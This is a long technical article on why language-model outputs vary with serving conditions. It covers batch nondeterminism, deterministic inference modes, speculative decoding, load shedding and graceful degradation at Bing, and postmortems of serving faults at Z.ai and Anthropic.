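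Reasoning models vary more because their outputs are so long. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 9.15 points. The percentage of heads in 30 coin flips has a standard deviation of 9.1 points, so the result is what one would expect if each setup simply produced a fresh attempt at the problems. On a test with 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. When Yuan and colleagues sampled answers at random and averaged many runs, the deviation between setups on AIME fell from 1.7 points with 16 runs to 0.4 with 64, which would not happen if the differences came from a real loss of quality.

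Batch noise can't explain the hypothetical service that scored 82% at night and 74% at noon. Even if the model answered every question afresh in each run, two runs of 1,000 questions would typically differ by a point or two. On a 30-question test, though, an eight-point gap could easily be noise.

### Making answers independent of the batch

The direct remedy is batch-invariant computation, in which kernels add each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With such kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman answers were identical. But the kernels were slower. Generating 1,000 short answers with an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds without them, 55 seconds with them, and 42 seconds after some tuning. vLLM now has a batch-invariant mode, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar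 one for SGLang.

Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36%. The mode slows every request in the batch, even if only one user needs it. With eleven requests running, throughput fell from 931 tokens per second to 415. Their own system, LLM-42, generates tokens at normal speed. For users who ask for deterministic output, it then recomputes the tokens in fixed-size groups and replaces any that differ. In the same test, it reached 911 tokens per second. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads every batch to the same size.

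Xin and colleagues' Detent keeps the fast kernels and fixes in advance which ones the engine will use. Its delay per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times normal for the engines' built-in modes. If these results hold up in production, added delay will be a weaker excuse for letting answers depend on the batch.

Yuan and colleagues tried computing in 32 bits, which makes rounding errors too small to change the outcome of most near-ties between candidate tokens. On the 500-problem test, the share of texts that diverged between setups fell from over 90% to 2.2%, but memory use and running time doubled. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before use, which takes 34% less memory than full 32-bit operation.

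A setting labelled "deterministic" may not make outputs repeatable for every model and configuration. In Qin and colleagues' tests of vLLM's batch-invariant mode, Llama 3.1 8B's outputs matched in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B and one of the two attention kernels tested, outputs matched in 193 of 296 comparisons across batches and in none of the 90 comparisons where the prompt was split into chunks differently. Their own engine, Vosti, has a computer-checked proof and passed all 5,488 comparisons, but it runs slower than vLLM's default mode. Exact repeatability would also let an outsider check an answer by recomputing it, which is the aim of *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026).

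### The medical-device study

*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) tested models on a task where users rely on single answers, each of which goes into a record. The model reads public documents that a manufacturer submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration and decides whether they show that the device meets a requirement. It returns a label (Satisfied, Not satisfied or Cannot determine), a short reason and quoted evidence.

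In October 2026, Suzuki sent 70 such prompts about blood glucose meters to seven commercial models, each through two services, five times a day on two days. The table counts the prompts for which the first day's five runs differed in some way. In each pair, the first number is for the developer's own service and the second is for a cloud platform.

| Model | Label | Passages cited | Any part of the output |
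|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 14 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 52 / 61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 / 0 | 11 / 1 | 31 / 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 / 10 | 23 / 28 | 70 / 70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 / 14 | 42 / 42 | 70 / 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 / 10 | 11 / 15 | 70 / 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 / 18 | 20 / 25 | 70 / 70 |

These figures don't measure batch effects. Most of the services rejected or ignored the request for temperature zero, so ordinary random sampling probably explains much of the variation. The exception, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted temperature zero and did no separate reasoning, but its labels still varied, far more through Anthropic's own service than through Amazon's. When Suzuki retested eight deployments of the other models at the lowest reasoning setting, more labels changed than before in seven of them.

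To isolate the effect of the batch, Suzuki ran an open model, Gemma 4 31B, on one vLLM server and sent it the same 70 prompts from eight concurrent senders, five times each. With batch invariance on, each prompt produced the same output all five times, and that output matched the one from an otherwise idle server. With it off, the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, the cited passages on 8 and the label on 5. Qwen3-32B's outputs also didn't vary with batch invariance on, but with it off the text varied on 50 of 57 prompts and the label on 4. Batch invariance made the Gemma run take 18% longer.

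This is clean evidence that concurrency alone can change a recorded judgment. Suzuki never measured which labels were correct, so we can't tell from this result whether concurrency makes judgments worse.

Within each day, Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled each prompt the same way in all five runs. Between the two days, the label changed on one prompt through the Gemini API and on two through Google's Agent Platform, although the model's name stayed the same. On Agent Platform, two runs of the same prompt gave different outputs 7% of the time when both were from the first day, 1% when both were from the second, and 52% when they were from different days. Batch noise is an unlikely cause, since it would have shown up within each day as well. New software or different hardware would fit better. The served model did change over time, but there is no evidence that load caused the change.

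Suzuki also built a complete assessment pipeline, from reading scanned pages to checking quotations, and ran it on 776 pairs of device and requirement. Every stage gave identical output after restarts, reordering, changes in concurrency and a move to another machine with the same type of GPU. Moving to a different type of GPU changed 34 labels. Of these, 21 went from Satisfied to Cannot determine and 7 went the other way. That is more lopsided than chance would usually produce, so a hardware change may shift the average as well as add noise.

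The outputs also depended on a scheduling setting, the number of prompt tokens the engine could process per pass. When Suzuki reduced it from 16,600 to 4,096, the outputs were still identical with one request at a time, but with eight at once, more than 110 of the 776 changed, despite batch invariance. An evaluator who tested this server one request at a time would have concluded that its outputs were repeatable. Suzuki works for the company that sells the pipeline, and nobody outside the company has reproduced the results yet.

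### Expert limits and shared scales

Batch-invariant kernels can only help if, rounding aside, each answer depends on nothing but its own request. Some designs break that condition.

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of separate sub-networks, the experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Some implementations give each expert a limited number of places per batch:

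$$\text{capacity} = c \times \frac{\text{tokens in batch} \times \text{experts per token}}{\text{number of experts}}$$

The factor *c* gives each expert some spare capacity. With 64 tokens, 8 experts, one expert per token and *c* = 1.25, each expert has 10 places. If 14 tokens are sent to the same expert, 4 of them typically skip it, so the model processes those 4 with less computation than it was trained to use. Which users' tokens skip the expert depends on what other people asked and on the order of the batch.

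Unlike rounding, overflow consistently lowers quality, but the effect isn't necessarily worse at busy times. The number of places grows in proportion to the batch, and tokens tend to spread more evenly in a large, varied batch, so a smaller share may overflow. The risk rises if many users send similar requests at once, or if the limit is fixed instead of growing with the batch.

Not every engine drops tokens. Detent made the text of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, identical whether the engine, SGLang, handled 64 requests at a time or all 1,319 at once, by fixing only the choice of kernels. This would not have worked if other users' tokens had crowded out some of a request's own, so SGLang evidently dropped none in that test. The result is weak evidence about the private software of large commercial services.

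Quantization can also let one user's request affect another's answer. Xin and colleagues point out that some 8-bit systems compute one scale for the activations of the whole batch. An unusually large value in one person's request then changes the rounding for everyone else in the batch, like the −0.90 in the earlier example with weights. Giving each token its own scale avoids this.

### When speculative decoding preserves the output

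Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small, fast model draft the next few tokens, usually two to eight, according to Gond and colleagues. The large model then checks them all in one pass. With the standard checking rule, users still get the large model's answers.

Let *p*(*x*) be the large model's probability for a token and *q*(*x*) the small model's. The system accepts a drafted token with probability *p*/*q*, or always if *p* is larger. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the small model proposes too rarely, in proportion to the shortfall *p* − *q*. The overall chance of producing *x* is then:

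$$\min(p(x),q(x)) + \max(0,\,p(x)-q(x)) = p(x)$$

Suppose the large model gives token A a 60% chance and token B 40%, while the small model gives them 80% and 20%. The system drafts A 80% of the time and accepts three quarters of those drafts, so it outputs A 60% of the time. It replaces the rejected drafts, which are 20% of the total, with B, bringing B to 40%. At temperature zero, the system keeps a drafted token only if it is the large model's first choice.

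The guarantee fails if the provider loosens the rule to accept more drafts. If the system accepted any drafted token to which the large model gave at least 30% probability, it would output A 80% of the time, as the small model does. Speculation helps mainly when the GPU has computing power to spare, so a provider may switch it off under load. If the rule had been loosened, switching speculation off would make answers at busy times more faithful to the large model.

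Rounding still matters even under the exact rule, because checking several tokens in one pass can change the order in which numbers are added. Qin and colleagues note that the resulting differences can change which drafts the system accepts. As with batching, this should change individual texts but not the average.

### The GLM-5 faults

Users of GLM-5, a model from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), reported garbled text, endless repetition and stray rare characters during complex coding tasks. Z.ai's engineers could not reproduce the problem in a normal test environment. The company described what happened next in its post "Scaling Pain of Coding Agent Serving", which *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* summarizes.

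The faults appeared only when the engineers imitated the live service and raised the load, and then in 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests. They came from the serving system rather than the model. Z.ai ran prefill and decoding on separate machines, and the prefill machines wrote their results into the decoding machines' KV cache. When a request ended early, the decoding side could give its memory to another request while the prefill side was still writing to it. The new request then continued from a corrupted record of its own text. A second bug let the engine start reading cached data before it had finished loading. Z.ai fixed both bugs by making each side wait for confirmation.

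Z.ai used speculative decoding to detect these failures. The large model rejects nearly all the draft tokens when the cache is corrupt and accepts nearly all of them when the text is stuck in a loop. Z.ai now stops an answer if the average accepted run falls below 1.4 tokens after the first 128 tokens, or if the acceptance rate exceeds 96%.

This is load-dependent degradation caused by a fault, like the eviction bug in the earlier example. It is less clear how common the fault was. According to the summary, the cache fix cut the rate from over 0.001% to below 0.0003%, but 3 to 5 in 10,000 is 0.03% to 0.05%. The higher figure may describe the artificial stress test, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

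At either rate, a benchmark of 1,000 single questions would probably miss the fault, and its average score would barely change. Coding agents are more exposed because they call the model repeatedly. At 4 faults per 10,000 calls, a task that takes 200 calls has about an 8% chance of at least one fault. At 0.001%, the chance is only 0.2%, but Z.ai handles hundreds of millions of these calls a day, so even that rate means thousands of corrupted answers daily.

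## Refusing requests and switching off features under overload

An operator can protect an overloaded service by refusing some requests, which engineers call load shedding, or by doing less work for each one, which they call graceful degradation. Load shedding changes which requests get an answer but not the model, while graceful degradation changes the product. The best-documented case of graceful degradation is Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

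### Deciding what to refuse

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its handbook on running large services, advises servers to refuse work early and with little computation. A server can, for example, return an error whenever more than a set number of requests are in progress. Short queues also help. If each request takes 100 milliseconds and the queue holds ten requests per worker, a new request waits a second before a worker starts on it. An overloaded server can also switch to answering the newest request first, since someone who has waited ten seconds has probably given up and reloaded the page.

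Many services refuse the least important work first. *HiLO* (Risvik, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the messaging service WeChat ranks logins and payments above instant messages, and that Netflix throttles minor requests so that films keep playing.

Language models complicate the decision because each request goes through two stages, prefill and decoding. *Mooncake* (2024) describes the serving system behind Kimi, Moonshot's chat assistant, which runs the two stages on separate machines. If the decoding machines are full when prefill ends, the prefill work is wasted, so Mooncake checks both groups before it starts. At first this made the load swing back and forth. The system accepted many requests while the decoding machines were idle, those machines filled up once prefill finished, and the system then refused everything until they emptied. To reduce the swings, Moonshot had the system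 predict how busy the decoding machines would be by the time prefill ended. In a replay of 23,000 real requests at double speed, the system refused 4,183 when it checked each stage separately, 3,771 with the early check, and 3,589 (about 16%) with the prediction.

Users experience a shortage like this as errors and delays. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026) reports that for almost an hour and a half on January 21, some customers got more errors and slower responses because the company had allocated too little computing capacity to the model. Anthropic fixed the problem by adding capacity, and its report mentions no drop in the quality of the answers.

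### Retries can prolong an overload

A program that gets no answer in time usually sends the request again. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, measured what this does to vLLM on a single H100 GPU. Requests arrived at 60% of the server's capacity, jumped to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, then returned to 60% for twelve minutes. The client gave up on each unanswered attempt after two minutes and retried up to three times.

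A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was back to normal eight to nine minutes after the surge when retries were off. But when retries were on and vLLM had no signal that a client had left, no request from those twelve minutes got an answer. The overload sustains itself because, if every request is sent four times, arrivals at 0.6 times capacity become 2.4 times capacity.

Cancelling abandoned requests raised the share answered to only 13% to 38% across three models. Retries spent so long in the queue that they typically reached the GPU less than half a second before their own deadline. In the traced runs, 79% to 85% of the prompt tokens that vLLM processed belonged to requests it later aborted. Limiting retries to 10% of first attempts restored service but left many requests from the surge unanswered. Attaching each retry to the original request, if that was still running, got every request answered,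 though some were late.

The test client timed out sooner than many real clients do. OpenAI's Python library waits ten minutes by default, and that limit applies to each pause in the response rather than to the whole response. Still, the experiment shows that a service can fail at moderate traffic because of a surge that ended ten minutes earlier. A tester who compared failures with the number of new requests would see no connection to load.

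### The answered requests are not a fair sample

Refusing requests that need a lot of computation frees the most capacity, so sensible policies tend to single them out. *Scheduling the Unschedulable* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler that gets a rough estimate of each answer's length in advance and computes a stress score from the provider's load, the queue and recent delays. When the score passes 0.45, it starts to postpone requests that need a lot of computation. At 0.65 it rejects those with very long expected answers, and at 0.80 it also rejects those with merely long ones. Over 20 simulated runs, most of the rejected requests had very long expected answers. The scheduler mostly postponed requests with long expected answers and never rejected those with short ones.

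The scheduler was designed to exempt short requests, so the result shows the effect of that policy and is not evidence of how providers behave. The scheduler also runs on the customer's side, and the tests used a simulated provider. But an evaluator who used such a scheduler, or whose provider applied a similar rule, would lose the longest tasks first.

The same study shows that refusing requests can make a service look faster than it is. With many long requests and moderate congestion, a simple quota system had a 95th-percentile delay of 21 seconds, compared with 45 seconds for the full scheduler. But the quota system completed only 70% of requests, compared with the scheduler's 92%, so it looked faster partly because some slow jobs never finished.

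A policy can disadvantage long requests without refusing any. In *Cascade*, Adnan, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) replayed production traffic on a simulated cluster running Llama 3 405B. A policy that favoured short requests met its target time for the first token on 83.4% of prompts under 1,000 tokens, but on only 16.3% of prompts between 16,000 and 64,000. The overall figure looked good because short prompts are far more common. An answer that arrives after the client's time limit has the same effect as a refusal.

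Suppose an evaluation has 900 short questions, which the model answers correctly 90% of the time, and 100 long ones, which it gets right half the time. The true score is 86%. If an overloaded server refuses 60 of the long questions, the same model scores 88.3% on the questions it answered, or 83.0% if the evaluator counts refusals as wrong answers. The evaluator could recover the 86% by resending the refused questions until they are all answered, or could at least publish the number of refusals so that readers know about the gap.

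### Optional parts on a dimmer

Google's handbook illustrates graceful degradation with a search service that, when overloaded, searches only the data in memory or ranks results with a faster, less accurate method. It warns that "the code path you never use is the code path that (often) doesn't work", and suggests regularly running a few servers near overload so that the degraded mode gets used.

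Klein, Maggio and colleagues (2014), in *Brownout*, turned the idea into a general design named after the deliberate voltage drops that prevent blackouts. The developer marks part of the program as optional, such as the product recommendations in an online shop. A number between 0 and 1, the dimmer, sets the probability that any given request gets the optional part. A controller then adjusts the dimmer to keep the response time near a target:

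$$\Theta_{\text{new}} = \Theta_{\text{old}} + \frac{1-p}{\alpha}\,(\text{target time} - \text{measured time})$$

Here Θ is the dimmer, and α is an estimate of the response time when every request gets the optional part. The constant p, between 0 and 1, sets how cautiously the controller reacts. Say the target is 1 second, α is 2 seconds, p is 0.5 and the dimmer is at 0.8. The measured time is 1.6 seconds, so the controller lowers the dimmer by 0.15 to 0.65. The response time drops to 1.3 seconds, then 1.15, as the error halves at each step.

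Klein and colleagues found that a prototype online shop needed four processor cores to serve recommendations to everyone, 0.4 of a core with the automatic dimmer, and 0.2 of a core with no recommendations. On fixed hardware, the dimmer let the shop handle ten times as many users.

A chat product could treat web search or follow-up suggestions in the same way. If two people sent the same request at the same moment, one might get the optional feature and the other might not. A tester could not detect a dimmer set at 0.65 from a single request, but would get the full version about 65 times in a hundred identical requests.

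### Bing's six product states

Before Microsoft introduced its current system, each service inside Bing protected itself from overload. Risvik and colleagues at Microsoft describe an incident that showed the weakness of this arrangement. Engineers launched a feature that made extra calls to a model shared by several parts of the search engine. Tests on a small share of traffic went well. After the full launch, a spike of less than ten minutes hit a data centre that was already near its limit. The model's service cut back its own work and stayed up, but the services that relied on it kept calling it at the same rate, and delays and errors spread.

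Bing's relevance score, OneDCG, which measures how well the results match the query, fell by 1.11 points in that data centre. Stability, the share of repeated identical queries that return identical results, fell from about 90% to about 63% and took more than four hours to recover. For two more days relevance dipped whenever load rose, until engineers reduced the extra calls. Load therefore degraded results in a live product, although the new feature and the spike were both needed to cause this.

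HiLO, in production since 2025, coordinates the cutbacks. Each service reports a load factor, a single number showing how close it is to its limit. A ranking service might base the number on processor use and a network service on the length of its queue. Every two minutes, HiLO combines the load factors and chooses one of six product states, from L0 (full quality) to L5. Each state has a preset level of cutbacks for every participating service. If HiLO fails, the services use their own rules instead.

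For one expensive ranking model, the states look like this:

| State | Cutback | Calls to the model | Loss of relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Fewer queries and documents per search | −3% | Under 0.1 points |
| L2 | More of the same | −7% | Under 0.1 |
| L3 | More of the same | −13% | Under 0.1 |
| L4 | More of the same, plus fewer model layers | −22% | 0.1 to 0.25 |
| L5 | More of the same, plus fewer model layers | −29% | 0.1 to 0.25 |

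Skipping the model altogether would cost far more than 0.5 points, which is why Microsoft prefers gradual steps to an on-off switch.

Microsoft's engineers test each state before using it. They first apply it to test traffic or copies of real queries and measure relevance, delay and capacity. Then they try it on about 0.5% of real users for one to three days, and later on 1% and 5%, while tracking revenue and engagement. Finally, they load the whole system to its survival target, which can be twice the normal peak. These tests cover the degraded configurations as well as the best one, while an evaluation on an idle server would miss the degraded ones.

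In January 2026, HiLO handled nine traffic surges, which lasted from about ten minutes to three hours and reached between 1.02 and 2.38 times the normal peak. Relevance fell most during the largest surge, by 0.425 points, which was within Microsoft's limit of 0.5. Bing stayed available more than 99.95% of the time, and in every surge it was degraded for less time than traffic was above its normal peak.

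The difference between 0.425 and the 1.11 points of the earlier incident may not be due to HiLO, because the circumstances also differed. Planned load tests offer a closer comparison. At about twice the normal peak, two data centres lost 0.05 and 0.02 points without HiLO and nothing with it. Searches that returned no results because of errors were also rarer with HiLO. The measured gain in relevance is therefore small, but these tests raise the load slowly, and coordination probably matters most during sudden spikes.

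Traffic was also a poor guide to load. In one Asian data centre, a shortage of capacity for a model kept the product in overload for about six hours a day over two days, although traffic was only 0.94 times its normal peak. HiLO held the loss to 0.14 points. During the January surges, by contrast, spare capacity often kept the product at full quality while traffic was well above the normal peak. An outsider who estimated load from the time of day would have been wrong in both cases.

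### What the relevance score misses

Microsoft's experiments on users found effects that barely show up in OneDCG. In states L1 and L2, a measure of how often people saw very fresh content fell by 11% to 15%. People also reworded their searches 0.14% to 3.49% more often, a sign that the first results had not satisfied them. Only the largest of these increases was statistically significant. L1 and L2 are mild states, and Risvik and colleagues warn that such measures can worsen further in deeper ones.

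For more than two weeks, a shortage of model capacity pushed several data centres into degraded states every day. Relevance and error rates stayed within limits and stability recovered quickly each time, so the problem looked less serious than it was. Microsoft now tracks how often, how deeply and for how long the product degrades, regardless of its quality scores. If the operator's own monitoring could miss a problem like this, an outside tester with a general benchmark would probably miss it too.

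HiLO is weaker evidence about chat assistants than about search. OneDCG rates search results and does not measure whether a model reasons correctly or refuses a dangerous request. The step that changes the ranking model itself by running it with fewer layers had passed its tests but was still awaiting deployment when Risvik and colleagues wrote.

HiLO also manages Copilot Search, a conversational search product built on language models, but there it only removes features. At L1 the Copilot tab moves to the right, at L2 extra suggestions disappear, at L3 some features that depend on the tab's position disappear, and at L4 the tab itself disappears. These changes all reduce the number of calls to the model without replacing it with a weaker one, so people who still reach Copilot Search during a surge may get the same answers as usual.

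### When a cheaper answer costs more capacity

Graceful degradation assumes that cheaper answers free up capacity. Sanabria (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Intelligence*, shows how that can fail if unhappy users ask again. Let S be the time one attempt occupies the server, d the chance that the answer fails the user, and ρ the chance that a user with a failed answer retries. Every request needs a first attempt. A second follows with probability dρ, a third with probability (dρ)², and so on. The expected server time per request, retries included, is:

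$$\tilde{S} = S\,\bigl(1 + d\rho + (d\rho)^2 + \dots\bigr) = \frac{S}{1-d\rho}$$

In Sanabria's example, a strong model takes 100 milliseconds and never fails. A weak model takes 60 milliseconds but fails 60% of the time, and 80% of users try again after a failure. The share of attempts that lead to a retry, dρ, is therefore 0.48, and the weak model's effective time is 60/0.52, or about 115 milliseconds. Counting retries, each request uses 15% more capacity than with the strong model. The weak model draws half the power, so it still uses 42% less energy, and a provider that looked only at its electricity bill would see a saving.

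Switching to a weaker model during a surge can make the queue grow faster. Suppose the servers can work on 3,000 requests at once, so the strong model finishes 30,000 per second, and demand rises to 33,300 per second. The queue grows by 3,300 per second. The provider then switches everyone to the weak model, which completes 50,000 attempts per second, but 24,000 of those return immediately as retries. This raises the total load to 57,300 per second, so the queue grows by 7,300 per second, more than twice as fast as before.

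The system can also get stuck on the weak model. Suppose the provider plans to restore the strong model once fewer than 2,200 requests are in the system. After the surge, demand falls to 20,000 per second. The strong model would have about 2,000 requests in progress at that rate, but the weak one, with its retries, settles at about 2,300. The count never falls below 2,200, so users keep getting the weak model long after the surge has ended. An evaluator who looked for better answers at quiet times would find none and might wrongly rule out load as the cause of the weaker answers.

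Sending only some requests to the weak model can still work. Suppose 30% of the traffic is simple tasks, on which the weak model fails 5% of the time, and 30% of the users who get a failure retry. The weak model's effective time on these tasks is then 61 milliseconds. Moving just these requests to it before the surge reduces the load to 2,940 of the 3,000 places, and no queue forms. Like load shedding, this policy treats requests unequally, so an evaluator who sent only easy questions would get a different model from one who sent hard ones.

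The trap in this example depends heavily on the assumption that the strong model never fails. If it failed one time in five and users retried at the same rate, its effective time would be 119 milliseconds, and the weak model would save capacity. The break-even point is a failure rate of one in six. Sanabria also applied the analysis to the models offered by five AI companies, using public data on speed, cost and quality. In 14 of 72 combinations of model and customer type, the weaker model was cheaper but took up more capacity. However, Sanabria assumed the retry rates, and the analysis treats retries as instant.

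Experiments at Bing suggest that mild cutbacks to a search engine do free capacity. Reworded searches rose by at most 3.49%, which adds very little traffic, and the slowest responses became 1.7% to 3.4% faster. Retries are more likely to use up the freed capacity when a model often fails at the task, especially if the user is a coding agent that retries automatically until its tests pass.

### What chat providers have said

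Sanabria starts from the claim that congested AI providers degrade service instead of turning customers away, but gives no evidence that any named company does so. The paper quotes a 2026 job advertisement in which Anthropic describes itself as "compute-constrained". That constraint gives Anthropic a motive to degrade service, but the company's own report on the January shortage describes errors and delays.

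In the spring of 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had become worse, and many suspected that the company was saving computing power. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged changing the tool's default level of reasoning but denied that limited computing capacity was the reason. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says "We never intentionally degrade our models" and traces the complaints to three product changes, all resolved by April 20. It also says that the company's API and the systems that run its models were unaffected.

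In this case the product users got did become worse over time, but there is no public evidence that load was responsible. The denial comes from an interested party, and outsiders cannot check it against the company's records. It also covers only deliberate changes to models, so it could still be true if a fault appeared under load, as happened at Z.ai, or if the company hid a feature at busy times, as Microsoft does with Copilot Search.

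## Sending requests to a different model or server

The gateway picks a server for each request, and in some products it also picks the model. Engineers call both choices routing. A routing rule can change the answer a user gets even when none of the models behind the gateway has changed. Load matters more or less depending on what the router is choosing between.

| Choice between | Trigger | Does load enter? | Does the user find out? |
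|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model, often on different hardware | Every request | Yes, in the choice of server | No |
| Older and newer versions | A release or retirement | No | From menus and help pages |
| Stronger and weaker models | A hard request or a used-up quota | Sometimes, through the size of the quota | Not always |
| Models with different safety rules | An automatic filter flags the request | Only if the replacement model is busy | At Anthropic yes, at OpenAI it has varied |

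### Copies on different hardware

A large provider runs many copies of each model and doesn't tell users which copy answered them. If the copies are equivalent, users have no reason to care.

In 2024, after users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that tens of thousands of servers all loaded the same frozen model file and ran the same software. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the statement on his blog.

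According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), by 2025 Claude ran on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each needed its own optimizations, so the same weights could run through quite different code. Anthropic holds these versions to a strict standard of equivalence, but three overlapping faults in August and early September 2025 made them fall short of that standard.

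### Anthropic's three faults

| Fault | Models | Dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests sent to long-context servers | Sonnet 4 | From August 5, with fixes from September 4 to 18 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1 | August 25 to 28 | Not published |
| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 | Not published |
| Compiler fault in word selection | Haiku 3.5 | August 26 to September 4 | Not published |
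| Compiler fault in word selection | Opus 3, probably | August 26 to September 12 | Not published |

The first fault was a routing error. Anthropic was preparing servers on which Sonnet 4 could take in a million tokens at once, and from August 5 the router sent some short requests there. Those requests got worse answers, though Anthropic doesn't explain why. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the rules that spread requests over servers. The change unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers, with the worst hour on August 31.

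A faulty configuration of the TPU servers caused the output corruption. A speed optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked questions in English got answers with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some of the code the model wrote contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2 and now tests for unexpected characters before each deployment.

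The compiler fault affected how Claude's software chooses the next token. Before drawing a token at random, the software keeps only the most probable ones, adding them until their probabilities reach a total such as 0.99. This requires sorting the tokens, which is awkward when the model is spread over dozens of chips. Anthropic therefore used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens quickly and should make mistakes only among the least probable ones.

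In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that on TPUs the software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The model computed probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into chip instructions, had converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. As a result, two steps could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it on August 26, 2025, when they deployed what they took to be a proper fix. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault. At certain batch sizes and in certain model configurations, the shortcut used to find the most probable tokens returned completely wrong results.

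Suppose the next word should have a 90% chance of being "Paris" and a 5% chance of being "Lyon". If a software error removes "Paris" from the options, the chance of "Lyon" rises to 50% and it becomes the most likely word.

This fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as which operations ran just before it or whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and later noticed that users' complaints about Opus 3 matched it. The engineers never reproduced it in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too. They then replaced the shortcut with an exact method that was slightly less efficient.

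The three faults had little effect on customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds. The routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and affected fewer than 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Neither platform had the other two faults. An evaluator who tested Sonnet 4 on Vertex AI that month would have learned almost nothing about the quality Anthropic's direct customers were getting.

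### Whether load played a part

In the postmortem, Anthropic blamed only the faults and wrote, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." An earlier notice, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), had qualified the denial with the word "intentionally". Like the company's 2026 denial, these statements come from an interested party and do not rule out a fault that appears under load. But the postmortem's detail makes them more believable, because a company hiding a rationing policy would have little reason to publish its compiler errors.

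The drop in quality after the load-balancing change on August 29 was a change over time, not load-dependent degradation. The average loss of quality was the share of requests that went to the wrong servers, multiplied by the loss on each of those requests. The change raised that share by up to twenty times and left the loss per request the same. It would have lowered quality just as much if demand had been flat all week, so scores from before and after August 29 would have differed even at equal load.

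Demand may still have influenced what share of requests the problem affected each hour. That share varied, and load balancers react to load, but Anthropic published no hourly figures that would settle the question. The worst hour was on August 31, a Sunday, and the open-model platform that Nixon and colleagues studied was busiest on weekdays, so that hour may not have been especially busy.

The compiler fault is more closely linked to load, since it appeared only at certain batch sizes and batches generally grow when a server is busy. The same server may have lost words at one level of traffic and worked properly at another. Nobody outside the company can tell whether quiet or busy hours were worse without knowing which batch sizes were affected. If the fault did vary with traffic, it was unintended load-dependent degradation, as at Z.ai.

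### Why the evaluations missed it

Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first, but none of this caught the faults. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the mistake may not show up in a final score. The company also admits it relied too much on noisy evaluations.

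Suppose answers from a long-context server were correct ten percentage points less often (an invented figure). With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average score would fall by 0.08 points, too little for an ordinary benchmark to detect. With 16% misrouted, as in the worst hour, it would fall by 1.6 points, which is still within the usual chance difference between two runs of 1,000 questions, so an engineer looking at the benchmark could reasonably have concluded that nothing was wrong.

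Users' complaints were the better signal, but they were hard to interpret. Each fault had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could open, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody immediately connected them with a routine load-balancing change. On September 9 Anthropic announced that it had found and resolved two faults. Three days later it added that one of them also affected Opus 3.

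Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the live system. Where a test runs matters as much as how sensitive it is, because a test sent directly to one healthy server never passes through the router. But when Claude Code got worse in spring 2026, Anthropic again found that its evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first.

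### Affected requests and affected users

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the routing error had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Yet even in the worst hour only 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went there. Both figures can be right, because each person sends many requests. If every request has the same independent chance *r* of going wrong, the chance that a user who sends *n* requests meets at least one bad answer is:

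$$1-(1-r)^n$$

At the initial rate of 0.8%, 45 requests give a 30% chance. A coding agent can make that many in an afternoon.

But the requests were not independent, because Anthropic's routing was sticky. Once a server had answered a message, the follow-ups probably went to the same server. Providers have a good reason to route this way, since that server may still have the conversation in its cache. If the first message goes to the wrong server, though, the follow-ups probably will too.

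The table compares a router that chooses a server separately for each request with one that chooses once per session. It assumes 1,000 hypothetical users who each send 100 requests, in five sessions of 20.

| Requests misrouted | Router chooses | Users affected | Bad answers per affected user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | For each request | 552 | 1.4 |
| 0.8% | Once per session | 39 | 20.3 |
| 16% | For each request | All 1,000 | 16.0 |
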